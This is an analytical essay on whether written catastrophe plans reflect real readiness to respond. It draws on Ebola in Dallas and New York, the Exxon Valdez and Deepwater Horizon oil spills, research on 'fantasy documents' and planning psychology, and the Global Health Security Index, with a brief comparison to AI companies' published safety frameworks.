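# Naming a catastrophic risk and being ready to respond to it

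## What readiness is, and how it differs from naming a risk

Emergency preparedness is the work an organisation does before an emergency so that it can respond well. Hospitals, governments and companies do some of this work in writing, by describing the harms they fear and what they would do about them. The rest is training people, buying equipment, deciding who has the authority to act, and practising. An organisation can do the writing well and the rest badly, and outsiders may find this hard to notice until an emergency happens.

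Ebola reached two American cities in the autumn of 2014. The virus spreads through the body fluids of sick people and kills a large share of those it infects. On 30 September, Edward Goodman, the hospital epidemiologist at Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas, told reporters that the hospital had "had a plan in place for some time now" for a possible Ebola patient (press briefing transcript, CDC 2014). He said that everyone likely to be involved in caring for one had met the week before the patient came, and that "because of that we were well prepared to deal with this crisis."

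Thomas Eric Duncan, who had just flown in from Liberia, came to the emergency department at Texas Health Presbyterian on 25 September 2014 with abdominal pain, a headache and a fever that rose to 102.9°F. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) records that staff treated him for possible sinusitis and discharged him. CDC had already alerted American health workers to consider Ebola in anyone who fell ill within 21 days of arriving from an affected country, according to *Ebola in West Africa*, a review of the agency's part in the epidemic. Duncan told a nurse that he had come from Africa. The nurse entered this in the electronic record but did not tell the physician verbally, despite an on-screen prompt to do so, and the software raised no alert, according to Relias Media's *A tragedy of errors* (2015), which summarises the findings of an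 independent expert panel. The department had not fully carried out its Ebola training. Duncan returned by ambulance three days later and died on 8 October. Two of his nurses caught the virus and survived. A year later, the chief executive of the hospital's parent company conceded that the hospital had been "not prepared to diagnose and manage" a patient who arrived without a diagnosis, as reported in KUT's *Independent Review Says Texas Health Presbyterian Was Not Prepared For Ebola* (2015).

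New York's health department began writing its Ebola protocols in July 2014, and from August the fire department's ambulance service and the public hospitals practised theirs in drills (Yacisin, Balter and colleagues, 2015, *Ebola Virus Disease in a Humanitarian Aid Worker*). On 23 October the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported that one of its physicians, who had returned from Guinea, had a temperature of 100.3°F. An ambulance took him straight to Bellevue Hospital, which the city had chosen for Ebola patients. The city's laboratory had a preliminary positive result within three hours of receiving his blood, and nobody else caught the virus.

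*Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also uses Dallas and New York, but warns against comparing the cases directly, because one patient was an uninsured traveller, the other was a physician who was checking his own temperature, and the first case is always harder. New York also had three weeks' warning from Dallas. Both cities had plans, but in Dallas the response broke down when a nurse had to tell a physician one fact. In New York, the parts that staff had rehearsed, such as moving the patient, went quickly. Nobody had finished the protocol for monitoring the 114 health workers who might have been exposed, and the city struggled to do it. The telephone reporting system took several days to set up, and managing the data at first took more than twelve full-time staff.

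### From threat model to readiness

A *threat model* is a written account of who or what could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and with what result. A *response plan* is a document that sets out who will do what once a named event begins. *Response capacity* is the people, equipment, authority and technical means needed for the response. *Readiness* is the ability, shown in a test or a real event, to use that capacity well enough and in time.

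In an office building with a restaurant on the ground floor, the threat model is a page in the landlord's file describing how a pan of oil catches fire, smoke climbs the main staircase, and people on the fourth floor cannot get down. Under the plan based on it, whoever sees the fire sets off the alarm, the receptionist calls the fire brigade, and a warden on each floor sends everyone down the outside stairs to the car park. The building needs the capacity to carry out this plan: an alarm loud enough for the fourth floor, a door to the outside stairs that opens, wardens, and a rule that lets a warden order a director out of a meeting. Readiness is whether everyone can get out in, say, four minutes, even when it is raining and two wardens are on holiday.

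Any of these steps can be sound while the next one fails. The threat model may be right, but the plan may name a warden who has left. The plan may be up to date, but boxes may block the door. Even if the alarm rings and the door opens, people may stay to finish their emails. A later step can also work when an earlier one has failed, since a building that empties quickly for a kitchen fire will also empty quickly for a gas leak that the threat model left out. The threat model mainly helps the landlord decide where to put the stairs.

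Public health researchers make much the same distinction. *A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) calls infrastructure, trained staff and procedures "capacities", and reserves "capabilities" for the ability to use them. Its example is a country with strong laboratories and skilled microbiologists that cannot mobilise them in time, or cannot get the results to decision-makers. The paper counts written policies as capacities, whereas the definitions above separate the plan from the people and equipment. This lets us ask whether those with a plan also have the people and equipment.

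AI companies publish their own documents of this kind, called *safety frameworks*, which set out the model capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The first came out in September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A typical framework starts from threat models, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. From these the company derives capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to make such a harm realistic. The company commits to testing its models against the thresholds and, as a model approaches one, to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and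 limiting what users can get out of it. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The frameworks consist mostly of threat models and plans. The capacity to carry out those plans would include staff on call and the means for a *rollback*, the replacement of a deployed model with an earlier version, but readers cannot tell from a framework how long a rollback would take.

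### Ways of checking

There are six common ways to check readiness, and they differ in what the checker sees at first hand.

| Method | What the checker observes directly | What the checker still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The text of threat models and plans | Whether the people and equipment exist, and whether anyone follows the plan |
| Self-report | An organisation's statements about itself | Whether the statements are true |
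| Tabletop exercise | What participants say they would do as a scenario unfolds | Whether they would do it, and how fast |
| Live exercise | People carrying out the response with real equipment and procedures | How they would act without notice |
| Unannounced drill | What staff do on an ordinary shift, and how long they take | What happens after the point where the drill stops |
| Real event | The response and its result | How the organisation would fare in a different event |

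A *preparedness index* scores a country's preparedness using documents, self-reports and sometimes expert visits. The best known, the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), rates 195 countries using only public information.

The US government's exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), separates exercises that people talk through from exercises that they carry out. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an event and the players discuss the problems it raises in a "no-fault environment". The usual product is a list of recommended changes to plans and procedures, which is useful if those documents need correcting. A drill tests a single function against a set standard. In a functional exercise, managers work under realistic time pressure, but the movement of resources is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies move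 people and equipment in real time. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also distinguishes drills from tabletops on the grounds that drills use real resources, and gives the monthly fire drill as an example.

Staff can prepare for an exercise they know is coming, and an unannounced drill removes most of that advantage. In *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026) sent actors into emergency departments and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands between January and June 2026. The actors had made-up pink eye, a cough and a reported fever, and if asked, they told a story about a sick duck. They recorded on their phones when staff gave them a mask and when staff put them in a separate room. Staff did both in 44 of 73 drills (60%), and the clinician wore all the recommended protective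 equipment in a quarter of the encounters. A review of the facilities' infection-control manuals could not have produced these figures. The figures are still limited because the facilities had agreed to take part, their coordinators received a handout on avian influenza beforehand, and some staff may have guessed that it was a drill.

Exercises simulate emergencies that seldom happen. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found little research on how well data from these simulations support the conclusions evaluators draw from them. Real events avoid that problem, but each happens only once, in its own circumstances, and investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards. Reviewers usually list the failures and corrections from an exercise or event in an *after-action report*, and its quality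 depends on what they ask. In a 2019 review, Stoto and colleagues describe a 2008 salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado. Laboratories identified the bacterium quickly, but officials took almost two weeks to find the source in the city's water supply. Their first debriefing did not address the causes of the delay. At a later meeting with a neutral facilitator, participants traced part of the delay to poor communication between the health authorities and the drinking water agency.

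### Three claims about documents and readiness

Criticism of written preparedness often treats three claims as one, although they need different evidence. Any one could be true while the others are false.

The *prediction claim* is that good documents do not predict good responses. To test it, a researcher needs document scores from before the event, an outcome measured the same way everywhere, and many organisations that faced comparable events. The claim gains support if high scorers fare no better than low scorers, and fails if they fare better after adjusting for how hard the event hit each organisation.

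COVID-19 offered a very large test of this kind, and Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, explain how it can mislead. Countries with strong disease surveillance earn higher scores and also count more of their dead, so official death tolls can make the best-prepared countries look like the worst performers. *Excess mortality*, the number of deaths from any cause above what would be expected in normal conditions, avoids much of this problem. A death toll at a single date also hides whether a country did well before the vaccines and badly after them. Their other objection would apply even with perfect data. Capacity may be "necessary but not sufficient", because using it takes political leadership and public trust. Since these vary so much between countries, the scores could measure something real and still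 predict little. A missing correlation would show that the scores are poor forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the things they measure are useless.

The *substitution claim* is that naming a threat or writing a plan causes an organisation to put less effort into response capacity later. One proposed mechanism is reassurance from a *symbolic plan*, one that comforts people but could not work. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Testing the claim means measuring effort, in money, staff hours or drills, and comparing it with what the same organisation would have done had it written nothing. The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers asked a random half of a group of hospitals to write an Ebola plan, then counted the hours of Ebola training in both halves over the following year. Less training at the hospitals with plans would support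 the claim, and as much or more would count against it. If an experiment weren't possible, researchers could use a law that made plans compulsory in some regions earlier than in others.

A weak correlation between documents and outcomes does not show that plans crowd out training. It would also appear if plans had no effect, if the organisations in most danger wrote the most plans, or if the outcome data were poor. Even a strong correlation between plans and effort could mislead. Suppose that a rich hospital would run 100 hours of drills a year and a poor one 20, and that writing a plan leads either of them to cut 10. If only the rich hospital writes a plan, it will drill for 90 hours and the poor one for 20. A survey would find that hospitals with plans drill more, although the only effect of the plan was to reduce drilling.

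The Dallas case doesn't settle the question either. Goodman's confidence on 30 September is consistent with the idea that having a plan reassured the people who held it. But according to Relias Media, the expert panel found that the emergency department was preoccupied with launching a trauma programme and streamlining triage to please patients. Nobody knows whether the department would have trained harder for Ebola without a plan.

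The *scoring claim* is that when outsiders such as funders, regulators or the makers of an index grade documents, organisations shift their effort towards documents. Testing this means tracking organisations before and after the grading starts, and comparing them with others that nobody grades. The claim gains support if the graded documents improve while drill results stay the same or get worse. If drill results improve as well, the grading has worked as its designers hoped. Stoto and colleagues' 2023 article describes the World Health Organization's expert-visit evaluations in those terms, as a way to find gaps and attract donors who will help to fill them.

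There is some evidence that oversight changes what people write. US federal preparedness grants have required after-action reviews for over a decade, and Stoto and colleagues warn in a 2019 review that these can become "box-checking" when nobody learns from them. They also cite a study of pilots' reports on near misses, in which pilots who expected someone to hold them accountable thought less about how things might have gone otherwise. This is a reason to worry about the content of reports that an overseer will read, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up drills for paperwork.

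The remedies also differ. If scoring is the problem, regulators can score drills instead of documents. That won't be enough if the problem is substitution, because an organisation will then prepare less after writing a plan even when nobody grades it.

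## Why a written plan might take the place of response capacity

Organisations lack response capacity for many reasons, and cost is usually the main one. The substitution claim is that the written plan itself can be another. For that to be plausible, having a plan must somehow lead people to do less. The best-known explanation of how this could happen comes from Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who has studied plans for oil spills, reactor accidents and nuclear war.

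Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) considers activities that could go wrong on a scale nobody has dealt with before, so nobody knows which response would work. An organisation that runs one can hardly admit this, because regulators, courts and neighbours want assurance that the danger is under control before they allow a pipeline or a reactor. Its experts therefore look for a familiar event that resembles the unfamiliar one. A power company that knows how to respond to storms models its plan for a nuclear accident on its plan for storms, and an oil company that can clean up a small spill in sheltered water applies the same assumptions to a huge one at sea. The resulting plan promises more than anyone can deliver. Readers take it as a sign of control, and the organisation becomes less watchful.

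Guillén (2001), reviewing the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, noticed that Clarke wavers over the last step. In some passages, Clarke says the plans have no effect because daily work goes on much as it would have without them. Towards the end, Clarke argues that they reduce vigilance and cause organisations to miss chances to learn. Only the later argument implies that plans take the place of response capacity. Guillén suspected that this argument was correct but wanted "a clearer and better supported answer".

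Clarke attributes the plans to conflicts among companies, agencies, courts and protest groups, not to a conspiracy. He says many of the people involved half know that the promises are empty. He told Grist, an environmental magazine, about a man who approached him after a conference of regulators and oil executives and said quietly, "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it."

### The oil-spill plans for Prince William Sound

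The tanker Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Five response plans covered such an accident. The most important belonged to Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the Alaskan pipeline for seven oil companies and had committed to respond first to any spill in the Sound.

*Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) describes Alyeska's plan as a vague 248-page document, perhaps two-thirds of it maps and equipment lists. The plan contained two scenarios, one for a spill of 4,000 barrels and one for 200,000. State regulators insisted on the larger scenario over Alyeska's strong objections. It was two pages long, opened with the company's view that such a spill was "highly unlikely", and assumed lighter winds than the scenario for the smaller spill.

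| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil lost | 8.4 million gallons | Nearly 11 million gallons |
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, seas under 5 feet | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Booms (floating barriers that hold oil in place) | At the ship within 2.5 to 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Dispersant (chemicals that break up oil) | No estimate of the time needed | 4,000 gallons in stock, nearly 500,000 needed |
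| Coordination | Every agency informed and in agreement | Officials reluctant to decide on their own initiative |
| Oil recovered | 65%, most of it at sea | About 14% |

The recovery figure for the real spill comes from *The Fate of the Oil Spilled from the Exxon Valdez* (1994), by Douglas Wolfe and colleagues, and the remaining figures are Clarke's. For two days the weather was about as favourable as the planners had assumed, and the response still failed. Workers had unloaded the barge that carried the booms because it was due for replacement, and reloading delayed it by ten hours. The plan also included a promise to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours of even the smaller spill. No major organisation did so for several days. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out themselves.

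Clarke doubts that any amount of boom could have held so much oil. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a 2010 essay for his publisher, he goes further and says that nobody has ever responded successfully to a spill on open water, even if success means recovering only 20% of the oil. But the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state set up to investigate, concluded that with a good plan, well carried out, the oil "might never have reached shore". If Clarke is right, nobody could have built the capacity to clean up a spill of this size, so the plan cannot have displaced it. At most, the plan displaced prevention, such as making tankers slow down for ice, or an honest public argument about whether to accept the risk. If the commission is right, Alyeska's response capacity could have been useful, and the plan could have displaced it.

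The commission's history shows Alyeska losing some of its response capacity. In December 1977, a state official compared the equipment listed in the terminal's plan with the equipment on site and found 137 of 170 pieces broken or missing. In the early 1980s, Alyeska replaced a team that worked only on spills with employees who had other jobs at the terminal. James Woodle, then the terminal's marine superintendent, said the average shift shrank from 18 people to between eight and ten. He also said Alyeska had five booms to show inspectors, but kept two ready for drills and had never used the other three. George Nelson, Alyeska's president at the time of the spill, thought the new arrangement was by far the best way to staff the work.

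State officials knew that Alyeska's spill plan overstated what its equipment could do. In July 1982 Dan Lawn, who ran the state's environmental office in Valdez, wrote that the company's answers probably satisfied the regulations "on paper" but that its oil recovery rates were 80% too high. Six months later the state approved the plan, saying that the company's scenario "demonstrates on paper" an ability to clean up a major spill.

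All this fits Clarke's account, but it also fits simpler ones. The commission describes cost-cutting, a court ruling that stripped the state of much of its power over tankers, a legislature unwilling to pay for inspectors, and years without a large spill. Clarke suggests that twelve uneventful years had made everyone complacent, and he thinks Alyeska cut its team because it trusted the whole system to be safe. Managers could have felt that way without any plan. Showing that the plan took the place of response capacity would require something like a memo in which a manager gave the approved plan as a reason for cutting the team, and Clarke's argument does not rest on evidence of that kind.

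The Alaskan record better supports a more mundane mechanism: paperwork takes time away from other work. The state's Valdez office never had enough staff. Officials took three years to approve one edition of the plan, and the three men who reviewed the next had other duties too. Reviewing the plan left staff less time at the terminal. Even so, the review led to some inspections that might not otherwise have happened, as the case for planning below will show.

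### Shoreham and the Gulf of Mexico

The Long Island Lighting Company needed an emergency plan before it could run its new reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could get people safely off that part of Long Island, and refused to take part in one. The company wrote its own, under which its employees would direct traffic and drive evacuation buses. Lee Clarke and the sociologist Charles Perrow examined this plan in *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996). Federal officials tested it in February 1986 with an exercise that included simulated accidents blocking evacuation routes. The company's staff were slow to respond to the accidents, and a federal licensing board later found fundamental flaws in the plan.

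The case adds to Clarke's theory the behaviour of people outside the planners' control. Planners at a utility can order their own staff to stand at a junction, but as Guillén notes, they cannot assume that emergency workers will stay at their posts instead of going to their families. They also cannot assume that only the people told to leave will do so. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but roughly 144,000 people left the area.

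Shoreham also shows that a symbolic plan can fail to reassure people. The county and the state fought the plan for years, and the plant never operated commercially. In Alaska, where by Clarke's figure oil paid for 85% of the state budget, officials had much less reason to fight. A plan seems to reassure people most easily when they already want the project to go ahead.

By 2010, federal law required oil companies to plan for a worst case. On 20 April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico began a leak that lasted 87 days. CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate* presented an Associated Press analysis of BP's 582-page regional plan and 52-page plan for the site. The regional plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife and named a professor as an expert four years after his death. BP said that it and its contractors could remove 20 million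 gallons of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that the well had leaked 2.2 to 2.6 million gallons a day, about an eighth of what BP said it could remove, but crews skimmed only a small fraction of the oil. BP had estimated a 21% chance of oil reaching Louisiana within a month, and a sheen arrived after nine days. A BP spokesman replied that the company had mounted the largest spill response in history and that many parts of it had worked well.

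The claim about removal capacity matters more than the mention of walruses, which was embarrassing but harmless, because federal officials had approved the claim before the drilling began. It shows that a company required to write about a worst case can still give its regulator an answer that assumes the best case. Clarke thought it highly likely that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water, just as Alyeska had assumed its experience with small spills would apply to large ones, but he said he did not yet have the details to prove it.

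### Other routes to an empty plan

Clarke's theory concerns rare catastrophes and a worried public. Erik Auf der Heide, an emergency physician, found something similar in ordinary towns that expected tornadoes and floods. His *Disaster Response* (1989) calls it the "paper plan syndrome", the belief that an organisation is prepared once it has finished a written plan. Planners can fool themselves in this way even when there is no outside audience to fool. He holds that a plan is an illusion unless it rests on valid assumptions about how people behave in disasters, comes with money and equipment, includes the other organisations that will respond, and is accepted by the people who will use it, who also need training in it.

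Auf der Heide's book also contains a rival explanation. Disasters are unlikely in any given year, so they get less attention than everyday business, and he reports widespread apathy towards preparing for them among the public and officials. An apathetic town council might write a thin plan because the law requires one, and buy no equipment because it doesn't care. Apathy would then have caused both the thin plan and the shortage, and getting rid of the plan would not lead the council to buy more equipment.

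John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already offered a more general theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a founding paper of modern organisational sociology. They argued that organisations adopt offices, procedures and policies partly because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and funding by doing so. The expected structure often gets in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart, a practice sociologists call decoupling. A school, for instance, may check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom look at what happens in their classrooms. Decoupling explains how an organisation can have a good plan but a poor capacity to respond for years, even if the plan makes no one complacent. This supports the weaker version of Clarke's argument, in which plans have no effect.

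Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, because an inspector might notice the gap. After Lawn had criticised conditions at the Valdez terminal, Alyeska's president asked in March 1986 that state officials give notice of their visits, preferably a day ahead, and accept an escort throughout. The head of the state agency agreed to most of this but kept the right to make unannounced visits.

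The law can encourage decoupling between written plans and practice. *A Planning Pandemic* (Glock, 2022) traces the spread of compulsory plans in the United States, where one magician submitted a 28-page disaster plan for a rabbit. A Massachusetts law requires companies to have a plan for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but not to follow it. When the federal health department required emergency plans from most of the healthcare industry in 2016, it estimated that compliance would take 3 million hours of work and said it could not quantify the lives saved. Some of those hours went into practising the response, because the rule also requires training and exercises.

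The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2009) extends Clarke's idea to what organisations write after a disaster. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, he argues that "lessons learned" reports often serve to prove that somebody in authority has "done something", and have little to do with real causes and solutions. Few people can contradict such a report, because the next disaster that would test it may be decades away. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, give an example from Hurricane Katrina. The lessons the White House presented in 2006 concerned planning, evacuation, communications and coordination. Nobody in the emergency services was surprised, because these were the known weak points before the storm.

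Birkland explains why bad plans survive real disasters, although Clarke's theory might lead one to expect the first disaster to expose the fantasy and end it. If the review after the disaster is also written for show, the organisation can fail, publish its lessons and go back to the old plan. This is only a tendency, and a Scholars Strategy Network policy brief (2013) based on Birkland's article says that well-structured investigations can still produce real learning.

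### Experiments on plans and intentions

All of these accounts rest on cases chosen because something had gone wrong. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, but those closest to the substitution claim were done with individuals, mostly students.

In *Consider It Done!* (2011), E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister studied how making a plan affects attention. In one experiment, students who wrote about important unfinished tasks kept thinking about them while reading part of a novel. Students who also wrote specific plans for finishing their tasks had no more intrusive thoughts than a comparison group, although they had not done any of the work. In another experiment, an unfinished goal made students worse at solving anagrams, and making a plan removed that effect too.

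Writing a plan brought some of the relief that normally comes from finishing, which looks like substitution on a small scale. But the experiments did not show that planners did less. The relief depended on how earnest the plans were, and the students who felt it were the ones who later carried out their plans. For them the plan worked more like a reliable reminder, which let them think about something else until the time came.

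Later studies have mostly tested related effects instead of repeating the original experiments. Michael Scullin and colleagues (2018) asked 57 young adults to spend five minutes at bedtime writing either a to-do list or a list of things they had finished. Those who wrote to-do lists fell asleep about nine minutes sooner, which fits the idea that writing tasks down quiets the mind. Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier (2025) pooled a century of research on interrupted tasks and found that people did not generally remember these tasks better than finished ones, though they did tend to return to them. That undermines one old explanation for why people keep thinking about unfinished goals. It doesn't refute Masicampo and Baumeister's findings, because they measured intrusive thoughts and interference as well as memory.

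*When Intentions Go Public* (2009), by Peter Gollwitzer, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, describes a situation closer to that of an organisation announcing its preparedness. It reports four experiments with fewer than 200 students in all. Law students, for example, stated their intention to make good use of opportunities to study law. An experimenter either took notice of the statement or ignored it, and the students could then work on legal cases for as long as they liked, up to a limit. Students strongly committed to becoming lawyers stopped sooner if their intention had been noticed. In the last experiment, students whose intention had been noticed already felt more like lawyers. The effect did not appear in students with weak commitment.

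The samples were small, and other research suggests that making a goal public can help. Howard Klein and colleagues (2020), in *When Goals Are Known*, found that people became more committed to a goal, and performed better, after telling it to someone they regarded as higher in status. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants, in which researchers prompted people to monitor their progress. Monitoring helped people reach their goals, and it helped more when they reported the results or made them public. A plausible reading is that praise for an intention can reduce effort, while having to report progress increases it. For an organisation, winning approval for a plan resembles being praised for an intention, and publishing the results of drills resembles reporting progress.

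Research on if-then plans gives the strongest evidence against a general substitution effect. An if-then plan ties an action to a cue, such as "if I have finished breakfast on Tuesday, then I will ring the clinic". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that such plans improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen planner would outperform a randomly chosen non-planner about 68% of the time. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) updated this work with 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people were motivated and had rehearsed them.

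Effects in everyday settings tend to be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent letters about free flu vaccination to 3,272 employees of one company. Of those whose letter gave only the clinic details, 33% came for the vaccine, compared with 37% of those whose letter also prompted them to write down a date and time. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to write down when they would exercise and found no effect on attendance. Having many plans may also weaken each one. Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller (2012), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found that if-then planning helped people who had one goal but not people who planned for several, partly because planning for several reminded them how hard it would be to carry out all the plans.

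#### From students to organisations

In these experiments, the person who made the plan also had to act on it. In a hospital or an oil company, a planner writes the document, a director approves it, and a nurse or a boat crew has to carry it out, perhaps without having read it. An if-then plan helps because the cue comes readily to mind at the right moment. An instruction to isolate a feverish traveller from West Africa won't come to a nurse's mind if it is only in a manager's folder. The research therefore supports teaching staff a few specific cues and actions more than it supports writing a long document.

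A student's cue also arrives sooner, within hours or days. When Alyeska sought approval for its last plan before the spill, it estimated that a 200,000-barrel spill would happen once in 241 years. If the instruction is "if there is a large spill, then put out the booms", nobody has to do anything until a spill happens. An instruction such as "if it is the first Monday of the month, then inflate all five booms" gives people regular work, but response plans usually contain far more instructions tied to an emergency than to a date. The benefits that psychologists have measured may therefore not extend to preparation.

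The reassurance explanation probably extends more easily from people to organisations. A risk manager who has finished a plan may stop worrying about the subject and stop raising it at meetings. A chief executive who asks whether the company is ready and hears that it has a plan may not ask about the equipment. But organisations have safeguards that a student in a laboratory lacks, such as a budget line that renews each year, a union that complains about missing equipment, or an inspector who visits whether or not anyone is worried. The experiments make it plausible that people substitute in this way, but they don't measure how often organisations do so or how much capacity they lose as a result.

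### The case for planning

Defenders of planning usually value the work of writing a plan more than the finished document. In writing it, the people who will have to cooperate meet and learn what each expected the others to do. They may find, for example, that two agencies have promised the same truck. A priced list of missing equipment also gives a manager something more specific than a general sense of danger to show a finance committee.

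The history of spill planning in Prince William Sound also supports this view. In 1977, reviewers of Alyeska's first plan noticed that the company had committed the same 11,000 feet of boom to three jobs, and asked for about 60,000 feet for the port alone. A Coast Guard commander proposed keeping two barges in the Sound with pumps, booms, skimmers and dispersant, one of them near Bligh Island, close to the reef that the Exxon Valdez would hit twelve years later. The gap was identified during planning, but Alyeska did not fill it, and the state lacked the power to make it do so. A former head of the state agency later said that its only real sanction was to shut the pipeline, which he had never considered.

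The plan review also gave officials a reason to watch Alyeska at work. In 1986 the state made its approval conditional on an unannounced exercise, which took place that November with floating oranges in place of oil. One state official judged the response acceptable, "but not by a wide margin". If the law had not required a plan, the state would have had no approval to withhold and might not have seen an exercise.

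After the spill, Alaska still required plans but changed what they had to contain. A 1990 law required operators of the largest crude oil tankers to have access to enough equipment and staff to contain and clean up a spill of 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. A company cannot meet this standard with a written plan alone, and an inspector can check the plan by counting boats and booms, although the count doesn't show whether they would recover the oil in a storm.

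The best quantitative evidence for compulsory planning comes from pollution control. Several American states, including Massachusetts, began to require factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without this requirement. Plants that had to plan reported larger falls in toxic releases and were more likely to change their processes to cut pollution at the source. The law decided which plants wrote plans, rather than the plants' own enthusiasm. Glock, a critic of compulsory planning, acknowledges strong evidence that some companies' environmental management systems improve results, though he doubts how much of this is due to regulation. Even if planning works well for pollution, it could work badly for disasters. A factory handles its chemicals every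 day and can save money by using less of them, whereas emergency equipment costs money every year and may never be used.

Clarke accepts part of this case. *Mission Improbable* discusses disasters that realistic planning made less severe, and in the Grist interview he praised the chemical industry and the airlines. His 1989 report recommends that organisations write realistic worst-case scenarios and invite outsiders to criticise them. According to a handbook for emergency planners printed in Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, good planning improves coordination and communication, but bad planning produces false security and stubborn leaders.

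Stated that way, the theory risks becoming circular, with "symbolic" meaning only that the response later failed. To avoid this, someone has to classify the plan before the disaster. That was possible in Alaska, where Lawn compared Alyeska's promised recovery rates with the rates he had seen at real spills, and another official checked the equipment list against the actual equipment. A third check is whether the planners allowed for things going wrong, because a plan that assumes calm seas and working communications has no need for flexibility. Karagiannis and Synolakis (2017), in *Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning*, observed emergency managers making plans during 50 disaster exercises in Greece, France and Malta, and found that the better plans had flexibility built in.

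### What the two views predict

The substitution claim predicts that training and spending will fall after a plan is written, while the case for planning predicts that they will rise. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts no change. The views also differ on several other things that a researcher could measure before a disaster.

| What to measure | If plans displace preparation | If planning leads to preparation |
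|---|---|---|
| Training hours and spending in the year after a new plan | Lower than in similar organisations without one | Higher, especially on gaps that the planners found |
| Effort around the date of official approval | Drops once the approval arrives | Continues until staff have closed the gaps |
| Leaders' confidence | Rises while drill results stay the same or get worse | Rises along with drill results |
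| Plans written by consultants and plans written by responders | Both reduce effort, since both reassure | Responders' own plans bring larger gains |
| A legal requirement to plan | Capacity falls where the law applies | Capacity rises where the law applies |

Choosing between the two views requires evidence of how much effort people made after finishing a plan, such as staff rotas, purchase orders and drill times from before and after its completion. Death tolls from COVID-19 and failures after rehearsals cannot show which view is right because they don't measure that effort.

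## Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19 outcomes

COVID-19 deaths are better suited to testing the claim that good documents do not predict good responses. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and its partners published the first edition of the GHS Index. Within months, COVID-19 had spread to most of the countries in the index. Researchers have since compared the scores with infections and deaths many times, but have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they estimated deaths differently and adjusted for different factors.

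### How countries get their scores

The 2021 edition of the GHS Index has 171 questions in six categories, according to NTI. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating the sick, and keeping international commitments. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers conditions that leave a country vulnerable, such as weak government, inequality and poor infrastructure. Each category counts for a sixth of the total score, which runs from 0 to 100.

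NTI's *Methodology* (2026), written for a new African edition, explains how researchers answer the questions. They read laws, policy documents, government websites and news reports, and take some figures from existing datasets. They do not interview officials, partly to save them time and partly to encourage governments to publish more. Most of the questions that require reading have a yes or no answer, such as whether a country has laws, plans or similar documents on diseases that pass from animals to people. On a question about staff who can enter places that hold dangerous biological material, a country gets three points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological tests, two points for any two of these, and one point for one. The points depend on what the regulations require, whether or not a laboratory has ever turned anyone away.

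The first five categories therefore rest largely on documents, while the risk environment category draws more on statistics and analysts' ratings of political risk. Governments lose points for keeping their biosecurity rules secret but not for publishing plans that nobody follows. NTI acknowledges that it cannot determine from public sources the average time between identifying an emergency and starting to respond. That delay would be one of the most direct measures of readiness.

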